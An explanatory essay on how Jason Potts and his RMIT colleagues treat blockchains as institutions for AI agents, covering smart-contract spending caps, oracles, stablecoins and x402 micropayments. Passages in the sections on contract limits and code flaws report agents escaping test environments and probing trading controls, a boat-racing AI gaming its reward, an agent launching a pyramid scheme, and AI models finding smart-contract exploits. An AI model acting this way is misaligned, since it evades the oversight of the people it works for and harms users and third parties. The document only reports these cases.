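# Jason Potts on AI agents as economic actors using crypto infrastructure

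## Who Jason Potts is and why he treats blockchains as institutions

Jason Potts is an economist at RMIT University in Melbourne who studies how new technologies change the rules under which people trade. Economists call such rules institutions, and the main ones are property, contract, money and the firm. Potts and his RMIT colleagues Chris Berg, Sinclair Davidson and Darcy Allen argue that blockchains, the shared digital records behind Bitcoin, are a technology for making institutions. The group later applied this argument to artificial intelligence. They argue that software that buys, sells and signs on people's behalf will need property, contracts and money in a form it can use, and that blockchains supply them.

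Potts came to the subject from evolutionary economics, which treats an economy as a changing population of technologies, firms and rules. According to George Washington University's undated biography, *Professor Jason Potts*, his work on economies as networks won the Joseph A. Schumpeter Prize in 2000. The biography lists him as Distinguished Professor of Economics at RMIT and a chief investigator at an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. He is also known for the idea of the "innovation commons". According to the podcast notes to Talk of Today's *Blockchain Economics & The Origins of Innovation*, innovation begins before the entrepreneur arrives, when people curious about a new technology pool what they know while no one can yet tell which business it will support.

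RMIT founded its Blockchain Innovation Hub in 2017 with Potts as its head, and announced it in *World's first research centre on social science of blockchain*. RMIT put a further $6 million into the hub in 2020. Potts was still its director in August 2024, but it is unclear whether the hub still operates. RMIT's current staff profile, *Darcy Allen*, dates Allen's term as deputy director to 2022–2024, and its profile of Berg, *Chris Berg*, doesn't mention the hub. The hub may have closed or merged into something else, though neither profile records this.

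### The parts of the system

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps and can take actions such as buying, signing or sending. Suppose a farmer's agent is trying to buy satellite images of a field for fifty dollars from an agent run by a stranger abroad. Whichever side goes first, by paying or by sending the images, risks getting nothing in return. When people trade, a card network, a trading platform or a court deals with this risk. Software has no legal personhood, meaning the legal capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, so it can use those services only through a person or company that is responsible for it.

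Crypto infrastructure (blockchains, wallets, tokens and smart contracts) gives the two agents another way to trade. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, which no party can alter alone. When someone sends a payment, the computers check the sender's digital signature and confirm that the sender has not already spent the money. They then gather valid payments into a time-stamped block and link it to the blocks before it, so nobody can rewrite an old entry unnoticed. Bitcoin has worked this way since 2009. Ethereum, which started in 2015, also stores and runs programs.

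A wallet is software that holds the private key, a secret number needed to move assets on a blockchain. The network checks the key but not who or what holds it, so a program can have a wallet as easily as a person can. The farmer's agent would probably keep stablecoins in its wallet. A stablecoin is a blockchain token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Stablecoins are a candidate for machine-native money, meaning money that software can hold and spend directly, without a bank account in a person's name.

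To protect both sides, the agent could pay its fifty dollars into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically when its conditions are met. The program would release the money once the images arrived. It can't check for the images itself, so it relies on an oracle, a service that reports facts about the outside world to a smart contract. If the oracle falsely reports that the images arrived, the program still releases the money.

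### From ledger to institution

The RMIT group studies blockchains as a means of making institutions, an approach it calls institutional cryptoeconomics. *Institutional Cryptoeconomics* (Berg, Davidson and Potts, 2017) presented the approach to general readers on the crypto news site CoinDesk. Davidson and Potts made the full argument with the legal scholar Primavera de Filippi in *Blockchains and the economic institutions of capitalism* (2018).

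Before people can trade, they have to agree on who owns what, who has promised what, and when something changed hands. Ledgers, such as land registries and bank accounts, record those facts. A ledger is useless if nobody trusts it, and for centuries people made ledgers trustworthy by giving them to a strong central body such as a state, a bank or a large company. Davidson and colleagues stress that this is expensive because central bodies need bureaucracies, their incentives become misaligned, and whoever controls the ledger can charge for access to it.

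A blockchain instead produces agreement about the record by having many computers verify each entry and rewarding them for doing so honestly. Smart contracts handle part of the enforcement. Together they do some of the work of a registrar, an auditor and a court, which is why Potts and his co-authors say that blockchains compete with firms, markets and governments. In their account, blockchains became a new way to coordinate economic activity in 2009, alongside firms, markets, commons, clubs, governments and long-running business relationships.

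Calling a blockchain an institution explains its benefits better than calling it a faster database. Bitcoin is a poor database, and the 2018 paper acknowledges that it was far slower and costlier than Visa or PayPal. The gain has to come from what users no longer need, chiefly permission from a company or government to transact. The two descriptions also lead to different predictions. A better database would cut costs inside banks and registries but leave them in place, whereas a new institution would draw activity away from them or make possible some kinds of trade that had never been worth organising.

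The economics behind this comes from three Nobel laureates. One of them, Ronald Coase, asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets work so well. His answer was transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and enforcing the agreement. A firm forms where instructing an employee costs less than bargaining with an outsider.

Oliver Williamson identified where those costs are highest. If a supplier builds a machine that only one customer can use, the customer can then demand a lower price, because the supplier has no one else to sell to. Williamson called this opportunism, or "self-interest seeking with guile", and argued that firms exist largely to control it, for instance by putting supplier and customer under one management. Douglass North, an economic historian, argued more broadly that societies prosper when their institutions keep transaction costs low.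 Coase and Williamson studied the cost of using institutions, and a reviewer for the Independent Institute credited the group's 2019 book with connecting that work to the separate problem of setting up and maintaining institutions.

The claim about blockchains follows from Williamson's. On a public ledger everyone can see who cheated, so cheating is riskier. A smart contract pays out as written, so neither side can demand better terms halfway through. If blockchains can limit both problems cheaply, some dealings that had to take place inside a firm can move to a network of strangers. Davidson and colleagues also argue from Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's theory that firms exist because somebody has to monitor a team. On Backfeed and Steem, two early blockchain projects, members judged each other's contributions and the software handed out tokens accordingly, so the members did the monitoring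 that a manager would do in a firm.

The paper also sets out the conditions under which its argument would be wrong, which matter for everything the group later wrote about AI. Firms run on incomplete contracts, which cannot specify what should happen in every circumstance. An employment contract, for example, says little about what the employee will do on a given day. A smart contract does only what its code spells out, so blockchains may merely "carve out" the parts of a firm that code can describe completely. The argument depends just as much on the assumption that firms exist mainly because of opportunism. If they exist mainly for some other reason, such as building up shared know-how, then blockchains might raise productivity without bringing "the institutional revolution argued here".

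### How AI agents entered the argument

AI agents were a late addition to this theory, and someone other than Potts wrote the clearest statement about them. The 2018 paper mentions machines only briefly, suggesting that networks of connected devices would outgrow any central register. In a paper on "hyperbarter" from the same year, Berg, Davidson and Potts imagined machines bartering with one another at high speed.

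In *Frontiers of the new economy*, a set of slides from December 2021 for an Australian academic audience, Potts (2021) called blockchain "economic infrastructure for next generation autonomous digital technologies". He argued that the commercial internet had never had its own money, identity, contracts or law and had relied on governments for them. Blockchains would now provide a digital version of each, with cryptocurrencies for money, smart contracts for contracts, and tokens for property. He did not say which autonomous technologies he meant, so the phrase is not evidence that he was thinking of today's AI agents.

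Potts (2022) mentions AI by name in *Digital 3*, his speech at the October launch of D3, a wider RMIT programme that the hub became part of. He listed it in a "supercluster" with blockchain, cloud computing and virtual reality. The speech is mostly about trust, which he said blockchains had "industrialised". Computers and the internet made communication cheaper, so people communicated far more, and Potts expected the same to happen with trust and cooperation. He also described the economy as a computer that runs on rules, most of them still slow and on paper, and looked forward to a "computable economy" in which software could read and combine all of them. The speech doesn't mention AI agents, though such an economy would suit them very well.

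Berg, Davidson and Potts tied the two technologies together in a 2023 paper that presents generative AI as "chaotic robots" that need institutions to constrain them. In an August 2024 lecture, Potts argued that an economy becomes digital when its institutions do, and that filling it with computers is not enough, according to Campbell (2024) in *Prof Jason Potts presents 'The Origin and Nature of Digital Economies'*. He thought ordinary groups of people could now cheaply set up a complete economy for themselves. By then his research also covered the economics of generative AI.

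Darcy Allen put agents at the centre in a November 2024 speech in Jakarta, covered in RMIT's *We are on the cusp of a technology-driven 'supertransition'*. He said that AI and blockchains combine to create "autonomous economic agents", which act for their users through smart contracts and cryptocurrencies. He offered this as one example of a general thesis, which he, Berg and Potts published as a short book six months later.

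In *Institutional Acceleration*, Allen, Berg and Potts (2025) consider five technologies together: AI, blockchain, quantum computing, cryptography and low-earth orbit infrastructure such as satellites. They argue that earlier technological revolutions changed how people organise things, while these technologies change how people coordinate with each other, and that people who study the technologies separately will miss this change. They call this shift a "supertransition" and expect it to make economies more open, complex and global.

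Allen's agents show why the combination could matter. An AI model can choose what to buy, but it has no means of its own to pay or to bind itself to a deal. A smart contract can't search for deals, but it can hold money and release it on time, so the two together can trade. Evidence can test this narrower claim about agents, but the thesis about all five technologies is much harder to assess, because trade can become more open and global for many reasons unrelated to blockchains.

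Potts appears to have made no statement devoted to AI agents in 2025 or 2026 beyond this joint book. Berg has since published his own book on AI, *Artificial Intelligence: A Classical Liberal Approach* (2026). In *Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, Wu (2026) reports that autonomous software now executes financial transactions with no human involved, under rules that regulators wrote without anticipating this.

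### Have blockchains displaced anyone?

A technology can record and enforce rules without replacing the organisations that already do so, as when banks adopted computers. Berg, Davidson and Potts devoted a 2019 paper, *Blockchain Technology as Economic Infrastructure*, to this precedent. In the 1990s many business writers forecast that information technology would transform the shape of the firm, but it did not. The paper's explanation is that looser forms of organisation still struggled with opportunism. It suggests that blockchains could change the firm where earlier technology did not, because they act on trust directly. The explanation is coherent, but it was made after the event, and it works only if a lack of trust is what holds large firms together.

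The group had been much bolder in 2017, when Berg and colleagues predicted the eclipse of the large public company "for many, if not most, industries". According to the organisers' summary of Potts's University of Pittsburgh talk, *Capitalism after Satoshi* (2020), he illustrated how a blockchain economy destroys a corporate one, just as markets destroyed feudalism. Neither prediction has come true so far.

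Critics had given reasons to doubt it early on. The Technology Policy Institute's *Is Blockchain Hype Revolutionary or Both* (2018) granted that the possible gains were enormous, above all in countries with corrupt registries, but warned that the underlying institutional problems are usually harder to solve than putting assets on a blockchain. For example, a perfect record of who owns a field does not remove the person occupying it. In *Smart contracts and transaction costs*, the economist Massimiliano Vatiero used Williamson's work to criticize the RMIT group. Williamson held that nobody can write a contract for every contingency, so the parties need an efficient way to adapt when circumstances change. A firm's managers make such adjustments every day, but automatic execution does not help with them.

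Blockchains have gone furthest in payments, but the figures are mixed. Stablecoins carried about $390 billion in payments in 2025, excluding trading and internal transfers, according to BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain company, which has no reason to understate the figure. That was 72% more than the year before. But the stablecoins in existence in January 2026 were worth about $309 billion, so the average coin was used for a payment little more than once in the year, and most of the money was evidently used for other purposes.

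The same source's example of success is KAST, a company that gives freelancers and migrant workers dollar accounts backed by stablecoins and connects them to local payout systems in more than 190 countries. A designer in Lagos gets paid in minutes with almost no fee, instead of waiting days for a bank transfer. She still has an account with a company, which relies on local payment firms to turn her balance into cash. The blockchain has taken over the cross-border part of the transfer. The 2018 paper allowed for this sort of carving out, which is far from the eclipse predicted in 2017.

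## Smart contracts as limits on what an AI agent can do

Berg, Davidson and Potts argue for joining AI to blockchains in *Institutions to constrain chaotic robots* (2023). They start from a defect of large language models, the text-predicting systems that drive most AI agents. These models can already do routine office work, but they also make up facts, improvise and misread what users want. According to Future Campus' *Blockchain offers opportunity to contain ‘chaotic robots’*, the three economists consider them too unpredictable to control any system that needs security, and see a big risk in letting them handle even email.

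Allen, Berg and Lane (2023), in *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales*, told a parliamentary committee that a model's creativity and its errors come from the same unpredictability. If they are right, training the unpredictability away to prevent errors would also remove part of what makes the model useful. The alternative is to let the model generate anything and restrict what its output can do.

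The 2023 paper proposes to do this with smart contracts. Users write down in code what the model may and may not do, and the model's instructions take effect only if the code allows them. Future Campus reports that the authors call this a "secure wrapper" around an instruction to a computer. A group of users only has to agree on rules for the system it is using, without anyone first having to solve AI safety on a "civilisational timescale".

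Berg, Davidson and Potts would rather not have a regulator write the rules, because it would have discretion in using its power over AI, and they say blockchains were a response to exactly this problem. They would prefer each group of users to have its own set of rules on its own blockchain. Allen, Berg and Lane similarly worried that licensing AI models could lock in early rules and concentrate the industry. Berg, Davidson and Potts conclude that language models are the "killer app" for smart contracts, because AI automates the work and the blockchain supplies the trust.

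The argument claims that hard limits make an unreliable agent useful, and that those limits should be on a blockchain. The first claim could be true without the second, and is much easier to defend.

### A fifty-dollar limit, step by step

Suppose the farmer who wanted satellite images also wants an agent to buy spare parts for her irrigation system. She deposits $300 in stablecoins in a smart contract that limits the agent to spending $50 a day, allows purchases only from approved sellers, and releases each payment only on proof of delivery. She keeps the private key that can change these rules or withdraw the money. The agent gets a different key, which can only send proposed purchases to the contract.

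| Request | What the contract checks | Result | What the blockchain records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes $32 of pipe fittings from an approved seller | The seller is on the list, and the day's total would be $32 | Accepted: the contract sets $32 aside | Seller, amount, time and order number |
| The agent proposes a $25 hose from the same seller | The day's total would be $57 | Refused | A failed transaction |
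| The agent proposes a $15 seal from an unknown shop | The day's total would be $47, but the shop is not on the list | Refused | A failed transaction |
| The courier reports that the fittings have arrived | The report carries the courier's digital signature and matches the order | The seller receives $32 | The report and the payment |

If no report arrives within, say, fourteen days, the $32 goes back to the farmer's balance. She can also use the failed transactions to see what the agent tried to buy.

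None of these checks depends on the model. The contract blocks the hose purchase whether the agent requested it because of a real leak, an imaginary one or a message a fraudster planted on a web page. The farmer doesn't need to understand the model to know that it can cost her at most $50 a day through this contract, and $300 in total unless she adds more money.

She does need to get the rules right. The contract has to count the $32 against the day's limit when the agent orders, because the seller receives the money only after delivery. If it counted payments instead, the agent could place six $50 orders in one morning and commit the whole deposit. The contract also has to define a "day", because if the limit resets at midnight, the agent can spend $50 at 11.59 p.m. and another $50 two minutes later. A human bookkeeper would probably question the orders in either case, but the contract would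 allow them.

### What the contract cannot see

The contract can enforce the spending cap but can't check whether a purchase is wise, so it would approve fittings in the wrong size, or the same fittings every day until the money ran out. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that an agent shopping for someone will reflect that person's wishes imperfectly, and that outsiders might manipulate its choices. A list of approved sellers keeps most outsiders away, but the sellers on the list still have a reason to manipulate the agent.

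Delivery raises the oracle problem because the contract relies on a report from its oracle, here the courier, who may be wrong or dishonest. Davidson and colleagues valued blockchains for producing agreement without a trusted party, but relying on an oracle reintroduces one. Using several independent oracles makes it harder to get a false report accepted. Morton, in *From lab to blockchain*, describes a proposal to use swarms of small, cheap robots as oracles. But if the box is sealed, even several honest oracles can't check whether the fittings inside are the right size.

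The contract also limits only the actions that pass through it. If the agent can use the farmer's email, it can order parts on credit from anyone, and the seller will send her an invoice. This is a serious gap in the 2023 argument, because email was one of its examples of a risky task, and sending an email requires no blockchain. The $50 limit holds only if the farmer also uses ordinary software controls to block every other way the agent could spend her money.

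Agents sometimes get past such controls. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, October 2026) reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently escaped their closed test environments. Agents also repeatedly tried and failed to submit trades on Quidax, a cryptocurrency exchange.

These incidents suggest that "chaotic" no longer describes the whole problem. A cap works well against random mistakes, since a model that errs at random will seldom find a way around it, but a capable agent with a goal may search for one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an AI system for scoring points. The system circled the targets, collected points and never finished the race. It was following its stated goal, which differed from what its designers wanted.

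Access to smart contracts can even make an agent harder to control. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) describes an agent that launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract after its user tells it to increase its holdings. The farmer wants code that her agent cannot override, but the same property could make this scheme technically hard for the authorities to dismantle.

### Flaws in the code

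Smart contracts routinely secure more than $100 billion of assets, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). If the code has a flaw, an attacker may be able to take the assets, and AI has become good at finding flaws. In a project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025 and tested AI agents on them in simulation. Because a model might remember a published attack, the team looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. On those, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together found exploits worth $4.6 million.

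EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the crypto companies Paradigm and OtterSec, tests whether agents can detect, repair and exploit serious flaws in smart contracts. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) report in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that agents detected up to 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. The two rates come from different sets of flaws, so they do not show that attack is easier than defence. Peng and his co-authors also object that the test covered only 14 combinations of model and software tools and relied on data from auditing contests. Newer models have overtaken those in both studies, so the results are probably a poor guide to what attackers can do now.

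For the farmer, the detection rate matters more than the exploit rate, because an audit that finds 45.6% of the flaws leaves more than half in place, and a thief needs only one. If she asks an AI model to write her contract's code, an unpredictable system is drafting its own restraints. A standard template would be safer, and Davidson and colleagues imagined open-source libraries of ready-made clauses. But a flaw in a popular clause would expose everyone who used it.

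People in the industry disagree about where this leads. Ido Ben-Natan, co-founder of the security company Blockaid, told Ang that there were "tons more hacks", though his company sells protection against them. Connor Howe, who founded the developer platform Enso, expects AI to make the whole system sturdier by testing every contract ever deployed. Such testing could well strengthen contracts that many people use and inspect, but it is less likely to help a one-off contract for irrigation parts.

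A bank can often reverse a fraudulent card payment, whereas a blockchain payment is normally final. The security expert Bruce Schneier objects to smart contracts for this reason in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, on Schneier on Security, arguing that a human process is itself a security feature. A smart contract saves the cost of a clerk, but it also removes someone who could hold up a strange payment.

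### Contracts with gaps

Even flawless code would cover only the cases that somebody had thought of. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that instructions to an AI system are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Nobody foresees everything, drafting takes effort, and whoever enforces the agreement cannot verify some of the facts.

Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise leaves out exceptions that both sides take for granted, even though it looks complete. The seller need not deliver if a hurricane has wiped out the crop, and the buyer need not pay for rotten peas. In contracts between people, law and custom supply these missing terms. A smart contract with an oracle that reports only delivery would pay the $200 even if the peas were rotten.

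Hadfield and Koh apply the same reasoning to an economy full of AI agents. They expect instructions to become increasingly general, such as "go make $1 million", and broad instructions leave much unsaid. People in firms handle what their contracts omit through informal understandings, which they keep because they want to go on working together. These understandings depend on shared norms, and it remains an open question how to build agents that can apply those norms. Hadfield and Koh also find it unclear whether users will be able to reliably control what an agent can do. Berg, Davidson and Potts hope to give users that control.

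Other scholars apply the objection to blockchains themselves. Vatiero (2022), in *Smart contracts vs incomplete contracts*, argues that courts often make both parties better off by filling gaps in contracts, and that smart contracts are designed to keep courts out. Howell and Potgieter add, in *Uncertainty and dispute resolution for blockchain and smart contract institutions*, that writing a complete smart contract requires enough foresight, and that this limits how far smart contracts can replace courts.

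The RMIT authors can reply that code only needs to cover the parts of a deal that it can describe completely. Davidson and colleagues argued that people who expect costly haggling later agree to less than would be good for them, so automating even part of a deal lets them agree to more. A limit lets the farmer delegate small purchases and decide on the rest herself, instead of having to approve every purchase or hand over her card. Her rules don't have to cover every case as long as she can afford the largest loss from a case they miss.

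This reply works well for an agent buying pipe fittings, but much less well for one told to turn $100,000 into $1 million, because any cap low enough to be safe would make the job impossible. Some experimental evidence supports the RMIT side. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Haupt and colleagues in which AI systems that learn by trial and error cooperated better once they could write formal contracts with each other. But that result doesn't show whether a contract can keep an agent faithful to its user.

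Ethereum's history also casts doubt on the claim that code removes discretion. In 2016 an attacker diverted $50–60 million from the DAO, an online investment fund built entirely on smart contracts. Members of the Ethereum community proposed rolling back the ledger to cancel the theft, and the blockchain split into one version that cancelled it and another, Ethereum Classic, that kept it on record. Vatiero warns that a majority could use the same power to favour itself, which would make contracts less certain. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), powerful stakeholders can change a blockchain's code and records whenever they agree to.

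So the choice is about who has discretion. The RMIT preference for many competing systems still has some merit, because users who disliked the rollback could stay on Ethereum Classic, while opting out of a national regulator is harder. But rules that users write for themselves mainly protect those users, and an outsider harmed by an agent would still need the law. The farmer would be in the same position if a flaw cost her the $300 deposit, because Ethereum's users would not split the network to recover so little.

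### When a bank would do

A spending limit doesn't require a blockchain. A bank or card company can cap a card at $50 a day and restrict it to named sellers. The bank checks these limits on its own computers, which the model can't reach, and it can freeze the card. Online marketplaces can hold a payment until the goods arrive. Inside a company, an ordinary permission system can let an agent read one folder without letting it change anything.

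People already delegate to agents on these terms. More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for AI trading agents at Robinhood, an American broker, by late September 2026, according to Ang. They rely on the broker to run the system and did not have to write a smart contract first. The unpredictability of language models is therefore a reason to limit agents, but the "killer app" claim needs a further reason to put those limits on a blockchain.

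That reason exists when the parties share no operator they both trust, as when the farmer buys satellite images from a stranger abroad. If her bank or the stranger's platform holds the payment, the other party has to trust it. With a smart contract on a public blockchain, both sides can read the code beforehand, the seller can see that the money is there, and neither can change the terms alone. A bank's spending limit protects the farmer from her own agent but gives the seller no assurance. The contract can protect both of them, within the limits of its code and its oracle. Card networks and marketplaces already handle many deals between strangers, however, so the contract has an advantage only in deals that they handle badly or refuse.

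Tricia Wang, who leads the Advanced AI Society, applies similar reasoning to the supervision of agents. She told Roberts (2026) in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* that people must currently trust AI companies to contain their own agents or trust an outside body to watch them. Her group wants agents to prove that they have authority for what they do and to leave logs that they cannot falsify. It would use shared ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Many of the group's members come from the blockchain world, but the first version of its standard is housed at the Linux Foundation, which has long hosted open-source software.

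Schneier sits on the group's advisory board, which is compatible with his objection to smart contracts. People can still decide what to do about a suspicious entry in a log that nobody can secretly alter, but a smart contract makes the payment before they can decide.

The contract can hold and release only assets that exist on its blockchain, so for a purchase the farmer needs stablecoins and the stranger has to be willing to take them.

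## Whether AI agents need their own money

In their 2018 paper *Beyond money: Cryptocurrencies, machine mediated transactions, and high-frequency hyperbarter*, Berg, Davidson and Potts imagined an economy in which traders would not have to accept any particular coin, because machines would swap assets directly. They returned to the idea in *Money, dequity, and the barter economy of the future*, a chapter of their 2019 book *Understanding the blockchain economy* that considers how money might evolve once AI and many cryptocurrencies make barter cheap. According to the publisher's description of the book, cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin might then bring back a barter economy.

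### What money saves

Money reduces the number of prices traders need. In a barter economy, each pair of goods has its own exchange rate, so n goods have n(n−1)/2 rates. For 1,000 goods, that is 499,500 rates. If one of the goods serves as money, 999 prices are enough because the other rates can be calculated from them. For example, a $25 hose is worth five $5 seals. Half a million rates would overwhelm a shopkeeper, but a computer can update them all in a moment, which makes hyperbarter a serious idea.

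Money also solves a second problem with barter, which is that each side must want what the other has. Calculating every exchange rate faster doesn't remove this problem. Suppose 1,000 traders each hold a different good and each want one of the other 999 at random. The chance that the trader who has what you want also wants what you have is one in 999.

Software could get around this by finding a loop of trades in which each trader hands a good to the next and everyone gets something they want. *Barter Machine* (Özturan, 2020) presents a similar system, an Ethereum smart contract that lets people barter tokens, digital collectibles and domain names, with a crowd of users operating the exchange. So crypto infrastructure can support trade without a common money. Alternatively, an agent could accept an asset it has no use for because the asset is easy to pass on. But if every agent does that,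 they will tend to accept the same few assets, and those assets become money.

Some evidence from people comes from a barter community in Toronto, whose members swapped used goods on a platform that also issued a digital token. Local stores accepted the token at a fixed rate. In *Money and Barter in the Field*, Wong (2025) found that total trades rose by about 57% when the platform unexpectedly increased the supply of tokens fivefold. All of the increase came from trades that used the token, while barter stayed the same. Money made possible trades that barter had missed, even among people who had joined to barter.

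Hyperbarter is in tension with the claim that agents need machine-native money. If software can pay with anything, agents need property that they can hold and hand over without a bank, but no single asset has to serve as money. Both ideas call for crypto infrastructure, but under hyperbarter agents would pay in many kinds of token. Daodu (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* that one dollar stablecoin, USDC, settles 98.8% of agent payments. The people who built the payment systems largely made that choice, so the figure is weak evidence of what agents would choose for themselves. Still, sellers have a reason to prefer a dollar coin whoever is buying, because they have to pay rent and wages in ordinary money.

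### An experiment with trading agents

In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, the writer Rohit Krishnan and the economist Alex Imas tested whether AI agents could trade without money. They gave each agent, which ran on a large language model, one good and told it to get a different one. The agents traded over several rounds, each taking one action per round, and an agent succeeded if it got the good it was told to get.

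The agents did well under pure barter when there were very few of them, but by 8 to 12 agents the success rate had fallen below 50%. Adding a central planner helped only slightly. Krishnan and Imas then let the agents give each other IOUs, since some historical accounts hold that money grew out of credit. This led to a few more trades, but the IOUs never began to circulate as money, even though the models could explain in conversation why a common money would be sensible. Finally, the experimenters set up an exchange where agents could bid and offer in money. Every agent succeeded, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents. With eight agents, the exchange handled 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages.

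The result doesn't refute hyperbarter. Every agent succeeded on the exchange, so some allocation of the goods must have satisfied everyone. A short conventional program could have found that allocation without money, given a list of what each agent held and wanted. The planner therefore did poorly because those models were bad at matching, a task hyperbarter would presumably leave to specialised software. Such software would need everyone to disclose their wants honestly, though, whereas a seller who takes money needn't know anything about the buyer's other plans.

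The experiment's conditions also favored money. Prices stayed fixed in the eight-agent run, and Krishnan and Imas acknowledge that a real exchange would face shortages of ready funds and different national currencies. The bartering agents were under no real time pressure, so they had little reason to abandon a failing method.

The agents did not invent money for themselves, which fits the RMIT group's broader view that AI needs institutions. Krishnan and Imas conclude that someone has to design these institutions from the top down, including identity, settlement, reputation and clearing houses. But the money in their experiment was only a shared unit on a central exchange. A bank or an online marketplace could provide the same thing, so the experiment does not show that agents' money needs to be on a blockchain.

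### How an agent pays three cents

Part of that case is that an agent can have a wallet but not a bank account in its own name, and that a program can decide when the money moves. The more practical part is that software often buys things that cost a few cents or less, such as one database search or one answer from an AI model. The Visa fee on a three-cent payment might exceed the payment, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), whereas a stablecoin transfer on Base, a blockchain run by the American crypto company Coinbase, costs less than a cent.

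Coinbase introduced a protocol for such payments, x402, in May 2025. The name comes from a code that web servers can send to browsers. The standard for web traffic has included code 402, "Payment Required", since 1997, but it lay unused for lack of a payment system that could handle such small sums. Suppose the farmer's agent wants a soil-moisture reading that costs three cents:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the reading.
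2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the address of the seller's wallet and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move three cents in USDC to that address.
4. A facilitator, a company that relays payments, submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The USDC contract moves the three cents, and the server sends the reading.

The farmer needs no account with the seller and doesn't have to approve the purchase. The facilitator can't divert the money, because it only relays a transfer that the wallet has already authorised to a named seller. But nothing in these steps holds back the three cents until the farmer has a correct reading, so a dishonest seller could take the payment and send bad data. That risk hardly matters for three cents, since the agent can use another seller next time, but it would matter for a $400 pump.

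*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the total network fees for 136.7 million x402 payments at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. That is small, but it is about 9% of a three-cent payment and more than twice the value of a payment of a tenth of a cent. Facilitators have been covering these fees, so buyers and sellers don't yet pay the full cost of their transactions.

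### How much of the trade is real

*Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial* (Vaughn, 2026) cites the protocol's own figures of 75.41 million payments worth $24 million in 30 days, an average of 32 cents each. That average is misleading. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, found that 87% of the payments on Base were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, so a small number of larger payments must pull the average up. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a total for August that is about a hundred times larger in dollars, from far fewer payments.

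| Source | Period | What it counted | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Payments on Base through known x402 facilitators | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Chainalysis, in FintecDaily | Up to September 2026 | x402 payments on Base | More than 138 million | Not given for Base alone |
| Vaughn | 30 days, reported by late July 2026 | The protocol's own figures | 75.4 million | $24 million |
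| Bitquery | August 2026 | Payments with the same technical form on five blockchains | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion |

These counts are hard to reconcile. If Ling and colleagues and Chainalysis counted in similar ways, Base added little more than a million payments between late June and September, far too few to include a month with 75 million. The $24 million figure may come from an earlier peak or a looser definition. Bitquery's $2.6 billion is easier to explain. Almost all of it went through a single bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains, and AI agents accounted for less than 0.01% of the total.

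Ling and colleagues made the most careful attempt to find the real customers. They traced each wallet's funding, grouped wallets with a common source, and checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the payer's group. In 21% of payments, the payer paid itself or the money circulated inside a closed loop. Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other in November 2025. Another 64% of payments stayed inside a linked group that wasn't completely closed. In one such group, 337 wallets that had started with $40 or $50 each made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which returned 98% of the money to the original funder.

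Payments inside a linked group aren't necessarily fake. A company that holds wallets for its customers might top them all up from one account, and its internal payments could reflect real purchases that the blockchain doesn't show. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for genuine commerce. The lower bound is the $187,861 that reached services listed in Coinbase's catalogue, and the upper bound is the $20.3 million that was not provably manufactured. Over the 280 days, that is between about $670 and $72,000 a day. Vaughn's estimate of real volume, $28,000 a day, falls within that range. The data company Artemis Analytics used a different method and reached a similarly bleak conclusion, that more than 95% of x402 activity was not exchange between a buyer and a seller, as Forkast reported in *The x402 Foundation Activated a 27-Year-Old Internet Code* (2026).

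Even the genuine payments may not come from AI agents, because nothing on the blockchain distinguishes an agent from a simple script. Sellers have earned little either way. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 different recipients, and just 249 of those had ever earned $10. The protocol clearly works, but a lack of customers is holding it back. The enormous payment counts mostly reflect how cheap it is to produce a payment when a facilitator covers the fee.

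### Paying with a person's card

Agents can already pay with their owners' money. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

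*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that OpenAI added in November, built with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. ChatGPT Wallet holds no cryptocurrency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user adds a card once. When the agent finds something to buy, the user sees the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The shop charges that number like any other card, and neither the shop nor the agent receives the real one.

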